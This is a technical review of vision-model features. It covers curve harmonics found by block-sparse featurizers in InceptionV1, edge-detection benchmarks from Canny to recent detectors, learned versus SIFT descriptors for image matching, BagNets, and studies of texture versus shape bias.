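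Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey. A later experiment on all of mixed3b also showed that features spread over more of the layer than expected. InceptionV1 divides layers like this one into branches with different filter sizes, and even the feature most concentrated in the branch Gorton first studied had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The curve features were among the most concentrated, so the first analysis probably captured them well, but it may have missed others.

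### One block for every orientation

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction with a coefficient that cannot be negative, so one feature cannot represent every orientation of a curve. Suppose a curve at angle θ produces the activity (cos θ, sin θ). An autoencoder with ten evenly spaced directions can represent ten angles exactly with one feature each. An angle halfway between two neighbouring directions is 18 degrees from each, so a single feature leaves an error of sin 18° ≈ 0.31. Activating both neighbours removes the error but uses two features for one curve. Two perpendicular directions can represent every angle exactly if their coefficients can be negative.

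Thomas Fel and colleagues developed block-sparse featurizers for such cases in *Structuring Sparsity*. These group directions into blocks and approximate the activity *x* with a few active blocks. In their ideal form, they minimise

½ ‖*x* − Σ *z*ᵦ*D*ᵦ‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

where *D*ᵦ contains the directions of block β and *z*ᵦ its coordinates. The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, not on how many coordinates a block uses. The length of *z*ᵦ gives the strength of the feature, and its direction gives the version of it, such as the angle of a curve.

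The researchers first tested the method on artificial data made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. Their three kinds of block-sparse featurizer recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the individual shapes, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data matched the method's assumptions, so the result shows that the method can find such shapes when they exist, but not that trained networks contain them.

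On InceptionV1, a single block was active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed them as one connected loop. The researchers conclude that separate curve features are an artefact of methods that allow only one direction per feature. To describe a loop with few active features, such a method does best to use many directions, each covering a small range of angles.

### The harmonics of a turning curve

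The curve block had 16 dimensions, although a plain circle needs only two. To see how it used the others, the researchers turned a drawn curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution to the activity, *m*(θ). Since the drawing ends where it began, *m*(θ) is a closed loop, and a Fourier series can write its variation as a sum of harmonics:

*m*(θ) − mean = Σ_ω (**a**_ω cos ωθ + **b**_ω sin ωθ)

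The vectors **a**_ω and **b**_ω are directions in the block. During one turn of the drawing, harmonic ω completes ω cycles. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

Adding the three with equal weights gives a simple illustration of a tuning curve, not a fit to any unit in the network. Each # in the plot below stands for 0.25, with negative sums to the left of the line and positive sums to the right.

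```
   θ    cos θ   cos 2θ   cos 3θ     sum

−180°   −1.00    1.00    −1.00    −1.00   ####|
−150°   −0.87    0.50     0.00    −0.37      #|
−120°   −0.50   −0.50     1.00     0.00       |
 −90°    0.00   −1.00     0.00    −1.00   ####|
 −60°    0.50   −0.50    −1.00    −1.00   ####|
 −30°    0.87    0.50     0.00     1.37       |#####
   0°    1.00    1.00     1.00     3.00       |############
  30°    0.87    0.50     0.00     1.37       |#####
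  60°    0.50   −0.50    −1.00    −1.00   ####|
  90°    0.00   −1.00     0.00    −1.00   ####|
 120°   −0.50   −0.50     1.00     0.00       |
 150°   −0.87    0.50     0.00    −0.37      #|
 180°   −1.00    1.00    −1.00    −1.00   ####|
```

All three waves peak at 0°, so they add up there and largely cancel elsewhere. The first harmonic alone falls to half its maximum 60° from the peak, while the sum falls to half its maximum at about 28°. After a ReLU, little remains except the central peak. Higher harmonics therefore allow a detector to respond to a narrow range of angles.

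The second harmonic, cos 2θ, cannot by itself distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated by 180°. The rotation changes 2θ by 360°, so cos 2θ keeps the same value. For example, it is 1 at both θ = 0° and θ = 180°. The first harmonic, cos θ, distinguishes these two orientations because it is 1 at 0° and −1 at 180°.

A mixture with too little of the first harmonic produces an echo, a weaker peak opposite the main one. For example, 0.5 cos θ + cos 2θ is 1.5 at 0°, −1 at 90° and 0.5 at 180°. The tuning curves in conv2d2 and mixed3a have the same form. Doubling the weight of the first harmonic lowers the value at 180° to 0.

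In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that some families of curve-detecting units repeat every 180 degrees because the units are "simply reading off the second harmonic". This describes the units' tuning but not its cause. The block is a set of directions in the space of a layer's activity, and the units are the axes of that space, so neither computes the other. The weights from earlier layers produce the tuning, as they do in the simplified arch detector.

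### What the null baseline rules out

A Fourier series can represent any closed loop, even a noisy one, so some variance in the higher harmonics proves little. The researchers therefore kept the first harmonic of the network's response and replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy. They passed the result through the same trained block and repeated this 200 times.

| Input | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
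|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Response after the curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First harmonic and noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Noise spreads its energy over hundreds of harmonics, so each receives very little. The measured second and third harmonics were more than 300 times as strong as noise would make them. The block didn't create them either, because an input with only the first harmonic produced no others, so they come from the network.

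The older description, in which several units have similar tuning curves centred on different angles, also predicts several harmonics, but the baseline does not compare the harmonics with that description. *Curve Detectors* reports roughly Gaussian tuning curves. If a family consists of identical, evenly spaced Gaussian bumps with standard deviation *s* in radians, the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to exp(−ω²*s*²). For a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the first four harmonics have 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variance, close to the shares in the network's raw response.

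This calculation does not appear in *Structuring Sparsity*, and it is only a rough check, because the real units are neither identical nor evenly spaced and the choice of 20 degrees is arbitrary. It suggests that the harmonics and the family of rotated detectors are largely two descriptions of the same activity. The block is the more compact description and includes the orientations between units. The calculation does not show whether later layers use the harmonics separately. To test this, one could change the activity within the block to match a curve at a different angle, then check whether the circle and spiral detectors in mixed4a respond as if the curve had turned.

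### Steerable filters and the energy model

*Structuring Sparsity* compares the curve block with the energy model but not with steerable filters, although the mathematics of steering is closer. The tuning curve in the plot peaks at 0°. Moving its peak to any other angle φ gives

Σ_ω [cos ωφ · cos ωθ + sin ωφ · sin ωθ], for ω = 1, 2, 3

The angle φ appears only in the weights, so six fixed quantities, a cosine and a sine for each harmonic, are enough to build a detector for any orientation. For φ = 90°, the sum is sin θ − cos 2θ − sin 3θ, which reaches 3 at θ = 90°. A unit in the next layer could combine the activity of mixed3b in this way to detect a curve whose orientation falls between those of the ten curve units.

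Gaussian derivatives are simpler cases of the same rule. The first derivative contains only the first harmonic of orientation, so steering it takes two filters. The second contains a constant and the second harmonic, so steering it takes three. Steering is exact for these filters because they act directly on the image and have a known formula. Steering the curve block would be approximate, because it comes after several layers of learned weights and ReLUs, and three harmonics leave 11% of its variance unexplained.

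The researchers compare the curve block with the energy model and say it does the same thing "one level up", using a few harmonics of a curve's orientation where the energy model uses a few phases of a local pattern. The energy model discards the phase, but the curve block keeps its coordinates, so the curve's angle remains available. The researchers acknowledge that this is the main difference when they discuss related models of complex cells.

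The block's length is the closest counterpart of the energy. For a loop with only the first harmonic, this length is the same at every angle, so it shows that a curve is present but not how the curve is oriented.

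## Trained edge detectors and local descriptors

Researchers designed classical features for tasks such as finding edges and matching points between photographs. Trained networks now score higher on the standard tests of edge detection and have taken over much of image matching, though both fields still use some classical stages.

### The Berkeley benchmark

Martin, Fowlkes and Malik introduced the Pb detector in *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, which distinguishes edges from boundaries. An edge is an abrupt change in brightness or colour, while a boundary is a line where one object or surface ends and another begins. A zebra's stripes have strong edges, but few of those edges are boundaries.

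The Berkeley Segmentation Dataset is a benchmark for boundary detection. People divided photographs into segments that represented "things" or "parts of things", and the segment borders are the correct answers. The current version, BSDS500, has 200 training, 100 validation and 200 test images, each segmented by four to nine people.

To score a detector, a program pairs each pixel that the detector marked with at most one pixel that a person marked. The two may lie up to 0.75% of the image diagonal apart, or about 4 pixels in a photograph of 481×321. Precision *P* is the share of the detector's pixels that found a partner, and recall *R* is the share of the person's pixels that did. The F-measure combines the two:

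*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a person marked 1,000 pixels and a detector marked 1,200, of which 840 were paired with the person's. Then *P* = 0.70, *R* = 0.84 and *F* = 0.76. A detector that draws the same outlines three pixels thick might mark 3,000 pixels, of which 900 are paired. Its recall rises to 0.90, but its precision falls to 0.30 and *F* to 0.45. The one-to-one pairing penalizes detectors that violate Canny's requirement to mark each edge only once.

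Several people marked boundaries in each image, so a detected pixel counts as a false positive only if it matches nobody's boundary, and recall is averaged over the people. Martin and colleagues scored each person against the others in the same way and found a median *F* of 0.80.

A detector can beat this human figure by learning which boundaries people usually agree on, without being better than they are at finding boundaries. If three people all mark the same 100-pixel outline, and each adds 25 pixels of detail that the others leave out, each person has a precision and recall of 100/125 against the others, so *F* = 0.80. A detector that marks only the shared outline has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.80, so its *F* is 0.89.

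Most detectors give each pixel an edge strength instead of a yes or no. The usual score, ODS (optimal dataset scale), is the *F* at the single threshold that works best over the whole test set.

### Scores from 1986 to 2026

Xie and Tu introduced HED, a convolutional network that outputs an edge map for a whole photograph at once, in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (2015). They list scores of 0.600 for Canny's detector and 0.726 for gPb, which extends Pb with larger scales and a cue computed from the whole image. HED scored 0.782, and 0.788 to 0.790 after they retrained it with more varied image sizes. *Richer Convolutional Features for Edge Detection* (2016) described a similar network, RCF, which scored 0.811 when it combined several image sizes, exceeding the human score.

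The best recent scores come from detectors built on very large pretrained models. *Amped* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.865 for its detector, SED. *MEMO* (Cheng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports 0.854 for its own, at the best of eleven settings for how much detail the detector draws, and lists 0.847 for SAUGE, a detector published in 2025.

| Detector | Year | Features | ODS on BSDS500 |
|---|---|---|---|
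| Canny | 1986 | Designed | 0.600 |
| gPb | 2010 | Designed cues, learned combination | 0.726 |
| HED | 2015 | Learned | 0.782 |
| People, against one another | | | 0.80 |
| RCF, several image sizes | 2016 | Learned | 0.811 |
| SAUGE | 2025 | Learned | 0.847 |
| MEMO | 2026 | Learned | 0.854 |
| SED | 2026 | Learned | 0.865 |

Canny scores low partly because the benchmark counts every real step in brightness it detects inside a texture as an error. Martin and colleagues observed that Canny also misses boundaries between two textures of similar brightness.

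Redesigning the gradient alone seems to gain little. A step of 10 grey levels is more visible on a dark background than on a bright one, so Garnung Menéndez (2026), in *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator*, divides the gradient by a power of the local brightness *I*:

*E*ₚ = ‖∇*I*‖ / *I*ᵖ

With *p* = 0 this is the ordinary gradient. With *p* = 1, a step on a background of 5 counts 40 times as much as the same step on a background of 200. With *p* = 0.25, which gave the best results, it counts 2.5 times as much. With the same smoothing, this version matched the ODS of a Canny detector with a single fixed blur, but a Canny detector with tuned settings scored higher.

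### How HED finds boundaries

HED starts from a VGG16 network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Xie and Tu removed its fully connected layers and last pooling step, which left five stages of convolutions. After each stage, they added a side output, a small layer that turns the stage's channels into an edge map and enlarges it to the size of the image. The receptive fields at the five side outputs are 5, 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide.

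A final layer combines the five maps *A*₁ to *A*₅ with learned weights *h*ₘ:

edge probability = sigmoid(Σₘ *h*ₘ*A*ₘ)

The sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss compares the combined map and each of the five side outputs with the human-drawn boundaries. Without the side-output comparisons, the score fell from 0.782 to 0.771.

About 90% of the pixels in a typical photograph lie on no boundary, so a network could be right most of the time by never marking anything. HED's loss for one map therefore gives the two kinds of pixel different weights:

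ℓ = −β Σ log *p*ⱼ − (1 − β) Σ log(1 − *p*ⱼ)

The left sum covers boundary pixels, the right sum covers all others, and *p*ⱼ is the predicted probability at pixel *j*. The weight β is the share of pixels not on a boundary. At β = 0.9, each boundary pixel counts nine times as much as each non-boundary pixel, so the two groups have equal total weight.

The scores of the separate side outputs suggest that most of the advantage over Canny on this test came from combining learned filters over larger areas of the image. The first side output covers only 5 pixels across, about as little as a classical edge filter, and scored 0.595, about the same as Canny's 0.600. The fourth scored 0.740, the best of the five. The fifth scored only 0.606, probably because its positions are 16 pixels apart, too coarse to place a boundary accurately. The comparison with Canny is rough, since the first side output was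 trained for the combined map as well as its own.

Hand-designed features remained useful for depth data. Xie and Tu also tested HED on indoor scenes photographed with a depth camera. They trained one copy of the network on colour and another on three hand-designed quantities computed from depth: horizontal disparity (larger for nearer points), height above the ground, and the angle between the surface and gravity. Averaging the two networks' outputs raised the score from 0.720 for colour alone to 0.746. Training on raw depth gave no notable improvement over the designed quantities. Xie and Tu concluded that careful design was still necessary for depth data, especially with few training images.

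### What a higher score leaves open

Much of the rise since 2015 comes from the networks' training data. SED uses the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained to outline objects and regions in a very large collection of photographs. When Gao and colleagues replaced this encoder with an ordinary vision transformer in the same size class, the score fell from 0.865 to 0.835. Cheng and colleagues pretrained MEMO on 400,000 photographs with boundaries extracted by SAM. *EasyControlEdge* (2026) adapts an image generator to draw edges. Even for HED, adding 100 images to the training set raised the score to 0.797.

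A benchmark score also says little about which features a network computes. PiDiNet, a small network from 2021, applies its weights to differences between pixels instead of to the pixels themselves. For a weight *w*ᵢ on the difference between a neighbour *x*ᵢ and the central pixel *x*₀, the sum is

Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − (Σ *w*ᵢ)*x*₀

PiDiNet's pixel difference convolution is equivalent to an ordinary filter whose weights add up to zero, like a classical derivative filter, so it ignores uniform brightness however training sets the weights. HED is free to learn filters without this property. In one published comparison, PiDiNet scores 0.789 and HED 0.788. Finding out whether HED learned similar filters would require inspecting its weights.

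### Thinning the edges

Non-maximum suppression, the step Canny's detector uses to reduce a blurry edge to a thin line, remained in use after learned filters replaced Canny's. Xie and Tu applied it to HED's output before scoring, and Gao and colleagues still applied it to SED's in 2026. Çetinkaya, Kalkan and Akbaş (2026) state in *MatchED* that all earlier detectors, classical or trained, need this step and a second thinning algorithm. Without these two steps, HED's score falls from 0.788 to 0.588.

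Trained edge detectors draw thick lines partly because annotators mark the same boundary at slightly different pixels. If a third of them draw a thin line one pixel to the left, a third in the middle and a third one pixel to the right, the best prediction for each of the three pixels is a probability of one third, so the network draws a band three pixels wide.

MatchED addresses this by changing the labels during training. It adds a small network of about 21,000 weights after an existing detector. At each training step, a program pairs predicted edge pixels with human ones so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of a pair is

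*C* = distance − α · confidence

and pairs that are too far apart are not allowed. Take α = 25, the value that gave the best results for PiDiNet, and a single human edge pixel with two predictions near it. One is at the same position with a confidence of 0.6, so its cost is 0 − 15 = −15. The other is 2 pixels away with a confidence of 0.9, and its cost is 2 − 22.5 = −20.5. The program pairs the second prediction with the human pixel and labels it an edge. The first becomes a non-edge, so training pushes its confidence down. Keeping the strongest response in a neighbourhood is also what non-maximum suppression does, but here the network learns to do it.

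MEMO builds its edge map over about ten steps. At each step, it predicts every undecided pixel but finalizes only those where its confidence is the highest in a 3×3 neighbourhood. Later predictions take the finalized pixels into account. Because MEMO was trained on thin lines, finalizing an edge pixel makes the pixels beside it less likely to become edges. Selecting local maxima this way is similar to non-maximum suppression, though Canny's version compares a pixel only with its neighbours across the edge.

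| Detector | ODS with thinning afterwards | ODS without |
|---|---|---|
| HED | 0.788 | 0.588 |
| SAUGE | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| MEMO | 0.854 | 0.836 |
| SAUGE with MatchED | 0.846 | 0.854 |

Çetinkaya and colleagues made the separate thinning step unnecessary for SAUGE. With another detector, RankED, the trained version scored about 1 point lower than ordinary thinning. The highest score so far, SED's 0.865, still depends on ordinary thinning.

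### Matching points between photographs

Matching, the task for which Lowe designed SIFT, lets a program join photographs into a panorama or work out the three-dimensional shape of a scene. The classical method has four stages:

1. Detection: the program picks out keypoints in each photograph.
2. Description: it computes a descriptor, such as SIFT's 128 numbers, for the patch around each keypoint.
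3. Matching: it pairs each descriptor with the most similar one in the other photograph.
4. Geometric verification: it keeps only the pairs that one consistent movement of the camera could explain.

Many of the pairs from the third stage are wrong, especially on buildings with rows of identical windows. To filter them, Lowe divided the distance to the best match by the distance to the second best and dropped pairs with a ratio above 0.8. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.60, the ratio is 0.5 and the match is distinctive enough to keep. If they are 0.30 and 0.33, the ratio is about 0.91, and the pair is dropped because either of the two similar patches could be the right one.

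The usual method for geometric verification is RANSAC (random sample consensus). For two photographs of a flat wall, four correct pairs determine how every point of the wall moves between the pictures. RANSAC draws four pairs at random, computes this movement and counts how many of the other pairs fit it. After many draws, it keeps the movement that fits the most pairs and discards the pairs that don't fit.

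If a share *w* of the pairs is correct, a draw of four pairs contains only correct ones with a probability of about *w*⁴, and *n* draws all fail with a probability of (1 − *w*⁴)ⁿ. A 99% chance of success requires 72 draws when half of the pairs are correct, but only 17 when 70% are. A better descriptor saves 55 quick calculations in this example, but the final result may be the same. Accuracy at matching patches therefore does not reliably predict how well the whole method works.

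### SIFT against learned descriptors

Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014), in *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether network features could replace SIFT descriptors for matching. They used features from several layers of two networks, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other trained without labels. To their surprise, features from both networks clearly outperformed SIFT.

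*Learning to Compare Image Patches via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) summarises results on a standard set of image pairs that differ in viewpoint, blur and other conditions. Features from AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, beat SIFT in most cases but not on blurred images. A network trained without labels did better than both, so learning good descriptors for matching does not require object labels.

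Three years later Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*, tested descriptors within a complete 3D reconstruction system. They compared the hand-engineered SIFT and two refinements of it, SIFT-PCA and DSP-SIFT, with four learned descriptors, ConvOpt, DeepDesc, TFeat and LIFT. The image sets ranged from photographs of a single fountain to large collections of photographs of the Tower of London. They measured how many photographs the system could place in the scene, and how accurate and complete the reconstructed cameras and surfaces were.

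The engineered descriptors performed well in these reconstructions, even though the learned ones had improved on SIFT at telling patches apart. As the RANSAC example suggests, one reason may be that later stages remove many of the errors a better descriptor would have avoided. Learned descriptors can also do worse on scenes that differ from their training patches, a problem SIFT doesn't have because it isn't trained.

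*Efficient Spatially Adaptive Convolution and Correlation* (2020) cites this evaluation and another from 2020 for the view that SIFT with RANSAC may still outperform the best learned methods "with the proper settings". Settings matter because the stages depend on one another. For example, a ratio-test threshold of 0.8 suits the distances between SIFT descriptors, but a learned descriptor whose distances are distributed differently may need another value. Tuning one method and leaving the other at its defaults can therefore reverse their ranking.

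### Networks for the other stages

Later networks took over more of the sequence. SuperPoint (2018) finds keypoints and computes their descriptors in one pass. Its training began with computer-drawn triangles, cubes and chequerboards, whose corners are known exactly. The researchers then ran the resulting corner detector on many warped copies of each photograph and combined the detections into training labels for the final network. SuperPoint still relies on the classical idea that corners are good points to match, and it still uses non-maximum suppression to thin out its keypoints.

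SuperGlue (2020) and its faster successor LightGlue (2023) replace the third stage. They process all the keypoints of both photographs together instead of comparing descriptors one pair at a time, so they can match a window in a row of identical windows by its position relative to a door. LoFTR (2021) also drops the detector and matches points on a regular grid, which helps on blank walls where a detector finds few keypoints. These systems all output pairs of points, and programs that use those pairs to recover camera positions normally still run RANSAC or a related method.

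DUSt3R, first released in 2023, replaces the sequence with a single network that takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel of both in a shared coordinate system. Two pixels match if their predicted points coincide, and the camera positions can be computed from the same points. VGGT (2025) extends this approach to hundreds of photographs and predicts the camera parameters and the depth of each pixel directly.

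SIFT remains in use alongside these networks. COLMAP, a widely used reconstruction program, has long relied on it for keypoints and descriptors. COLMAP also produced the camera positions and depth maps in MegaDepth, a collection of tourist photographs used to train SuperGlue, LoFTR, DUSt3R and others. Networks that no longer compute SIFT have therefore learned partly from scenes that SIFT helped reconstruct. The training data contain the reconstructed geometry but not the SIFT descriptors, so this does not make the networks' features resemble SIFT.

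### HOG as a training target

*Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2021) introduced MaskFeat, which trains vision transformers without labels by having them predict an engineered descriptor, HOG. MaskFeat hides some patches of an image or video, and the network predicts their HOG histograms from the visible patches. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual histograms. Researchers then train the network further on a task such as classification.

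Other targets considered included codes from a separately trained image-compression network, and features or class predictions from trained recognition networks. These all require training another network first, while HOG needs only a fixed calculation. HOG worked particularly well as a target, but the contrast normalisation was essential.

The normalisation probably matters because it removes information that can't be inferred from the visible patches. Suppose a hidden patch shows part of a fence whose brightness depends on an unseen shadow. The visible fence on either side shows the direction and spacing of the boards, but not how dark the shadow is. If the network had to predict pixels or unnormalised gradients, the loss would penalise wrong guesses about the shadow. Normalised HOG values barely change with how dark a uniform shadow is, so the loss depends mainly on the boards.

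MaskFeat's success suggests that HOG keeps much of the information useful for recognition, such as the local arrangement of edges, and discards much that is not useful. This fits the inversions of HOG, which recovered outlines and coarse texture but no colour or absolute brightness. MaskFeat's success is weaker evidence about the network's own features. To predict the histograms well, the network must represent edge directions in its last layer. But the loss depends only on the final prediction, so the network can reach it in ways HOG cannot, such as recognising a fence and inferring that a hidden patch contains boards.

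## Visual words, parts and spatial layout

A descriptor such as SIFT or HOG covers a small part of a photograph, so a recogniser has to combine thousands of them to identify an object. Some classical systems counted local patterns and largely ignored their positions, while others looked for an object's parts in a particular arrangement. Researchers have compared convolutional networks with both kinds of system, partly by building networks that can only add up local evidence and partly by rewriting part-based detectors as networks.

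### Counting visual words

The bag of visual words is adapted from text analysis, where a program describes a document by counting how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs, ignoring word order. Images have no ready-made words, so the program first builds a vocabulary, called a codebook, by clustering descriptors from many training images. The k-means algorithm, for example, assigns every descriptor to the nearest of *k* cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Each centre is then a visual word. To classify a new image, the program replaces each of its descriptors with the nearest visual word, counts the words, and passes the counts to a classifier.

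Suppose a codebook has three words, which mostly match spokes, tyres and grass, and a photograph has 30, 20 and 50 patches assigned to them. If a linear classifier's weights for "bicycle" are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, the score is 6 + 2 − 2.5 = 5.5. Adding up the weight of each patch's word gives the same total, so each patch contributes a fixed amount of evidence, wherever it lies and whatever surrounds it. A pile of loose wheels on a lawn could therefore score as highly as a bicycle.

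Spatial pyramids, which Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce introduced in 2006, restore some of the layout. The method divides the image into several grids, from coarse to fine, counts the words in each cell and joins the counts. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector by Uijlings and colleagues that uses a four-level pyramid and three kinds of SIFT descriptor, with 4,000 words for each kind. The grids have 1, 4, 9 and 16 cells, 30 in total, so the detector represents each region of the image with 30 × 3 × 4,000 = 360,000 numbers.

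Fisher vectors, the encoding used in the recogniser of about 2010, record more than which cluster each descriptor belongs to. For example, if a cluster of one-dimensional descriptors has centre 10 and standard deviation 2, one image might have descriptors 11 and 13 in that cluster, and another might have 7 and 9. A word count gives 2 for both images. The Fisher vector records the average offset from the centre in standard deviations, which is 1 for the first image and −1 for the second. It also records a similar measure of spread.

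### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a trained network can classify images when it ignores layout beyond a small patch. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones. This keeps the receptive field in the last layer at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. For each patch *p*, the network computes a vector **f**ₚ of 2,048 features. The evidence for class *c* is the average over all *N* patches:

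ℓ_c = (1/*N*) Σₚ **w**_c · **f**ₚ

As with visual words, rearranging the patches leaves the result unchanged.

BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. The best entry with engineered features in the 2012 contest reached 73.8%, using coarse layout and much longer feature vectors. A network can therefore far outperform classical systems on this benchmark while combining information across the image only by averaging.

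The patches that gave the most evidence for a class were sometimes surprising. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in these photographs hold the fish up. One BagNet mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the photograph also showed pieces of green cucumber with apple-like edges.

BagNets add up evidence as a bag of visual words does, but they have no codebook. A classical codebook assigns each patch to one of a few thousand clusters without using the class labels, whereas a BagNet's features vary continuously and are trained to separate the classes. Brendel and Bethge also tested a version closer to counting visual words, in which they replaced each patch's evidence with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a well-chosen threshold, BagNet-33 lost only 3 to 4 points of accuracy, so counting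 patches by their learned evidence worked nearly as well as averaging that evidence.

### Tests on ordinary networks

A BagNet has to work this way, but an ordinary network can use the whole image. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks still behave like BagNets.

They first scrambled photographs with a texture synthesis program, which preserves the correlations between a network's hidden features but not the features' positions. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. The result shows that these correlations are enough for VGG16 to classify most of the images, but not that it would tolerate every kind of scrambling. The program does not work with ResNets or DenseNets, for reasons not fully understood.

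A second test measured whether distant parts of an image contribute independently. Let ℓ(*x*) be the evidence for a class in image *x*, and let *mᵢ* stand for masking patch *i*. If the contributions simply add up, then

ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* with all *mᵢ*) = Σᵢ [ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* with *mᵢ* only)]

Suppose masking either wheel of a bicycle lowers a model's evidence for "bicycle" by 2. In an additive model, masking both wheels lowers it by 4. If a network needs at least one wheel to recognize the bicycle, masking both might lower it by 7. The researchers masked separate squares covering a quarter of each image, then correlated the effect of masking them together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. VGG16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

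Ordinary networks depend on many of the same patches as BagNets. Masking the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels that BagNet-17 ranked highest, about 13% of the image, lowered the average probability of ResNet-50's leading class to 0.263. Masking squares chosen by the best of four methods that analyse ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.379.

Agrawal and colleagues tested how much position matters in AlexNet by randomly rearranging the positions in its fifth convolutional layer, separately for each image, and training a linear classifier on the result. On PASCAL VOC 2007, mAP fell from 65.6 to 59.5. Keeping only each channel's largest response, which discards position, gave 62.5. For detection, which requires locating the object, keeping only the largest responses lowered mAP from 47.6 to 25.4. AlexNet may still use layout despite the small loss in classification, because each unit in the fifth layer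 covers an area 163 pixels wide and can respond to an arrangement within it. In the first layer, where units cover much less, rearranging positions lowered mAP from 25.1 to 15.1.

Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks improved on bags of features mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. Their evidence is strong for VGG16 but weaker for deeper networks, which rely more on combining distant parts of the image.

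### Texture against shape

A network that relies on small patches should recognise an object's surface more easily than its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 "cue-conflict" images from 16 categories, in which surface and outline conflict. They made the images with style transfer, which redraws one image with the local patterns of another, giving a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose a category.

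The usual measure is shape bias:

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

where *n*ₛ counts answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ those that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, InceptionV1's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG16's 17.2%. A network with selective curve detectors, such as InceptionV1, can therefore still base most of these decisions on texture.

To find out whether this bias comes from the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer helps to identify the object. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. BagNets trained on the same images did poorly:

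| Network | Patch size | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

ResNet-50 can learn to use larger shapes when small patches are not enough. It needs them less on ordinary ImageNet, although its error rate there is still about half that of BagNet-33.

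### Training images and augmentation

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also traced the bias mainly to the training images. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so convolution does not prevent them from learning shape.

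One cause of the bias is random cropping during training. A crop may contain as little as 8% of the photograph, so it often cuts off the object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. With central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect:

| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
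|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The bias is a ratio that leaves out answers matching neither cue. The standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

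### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict images. The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the image. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the categories' outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

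Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut photographs into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

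| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
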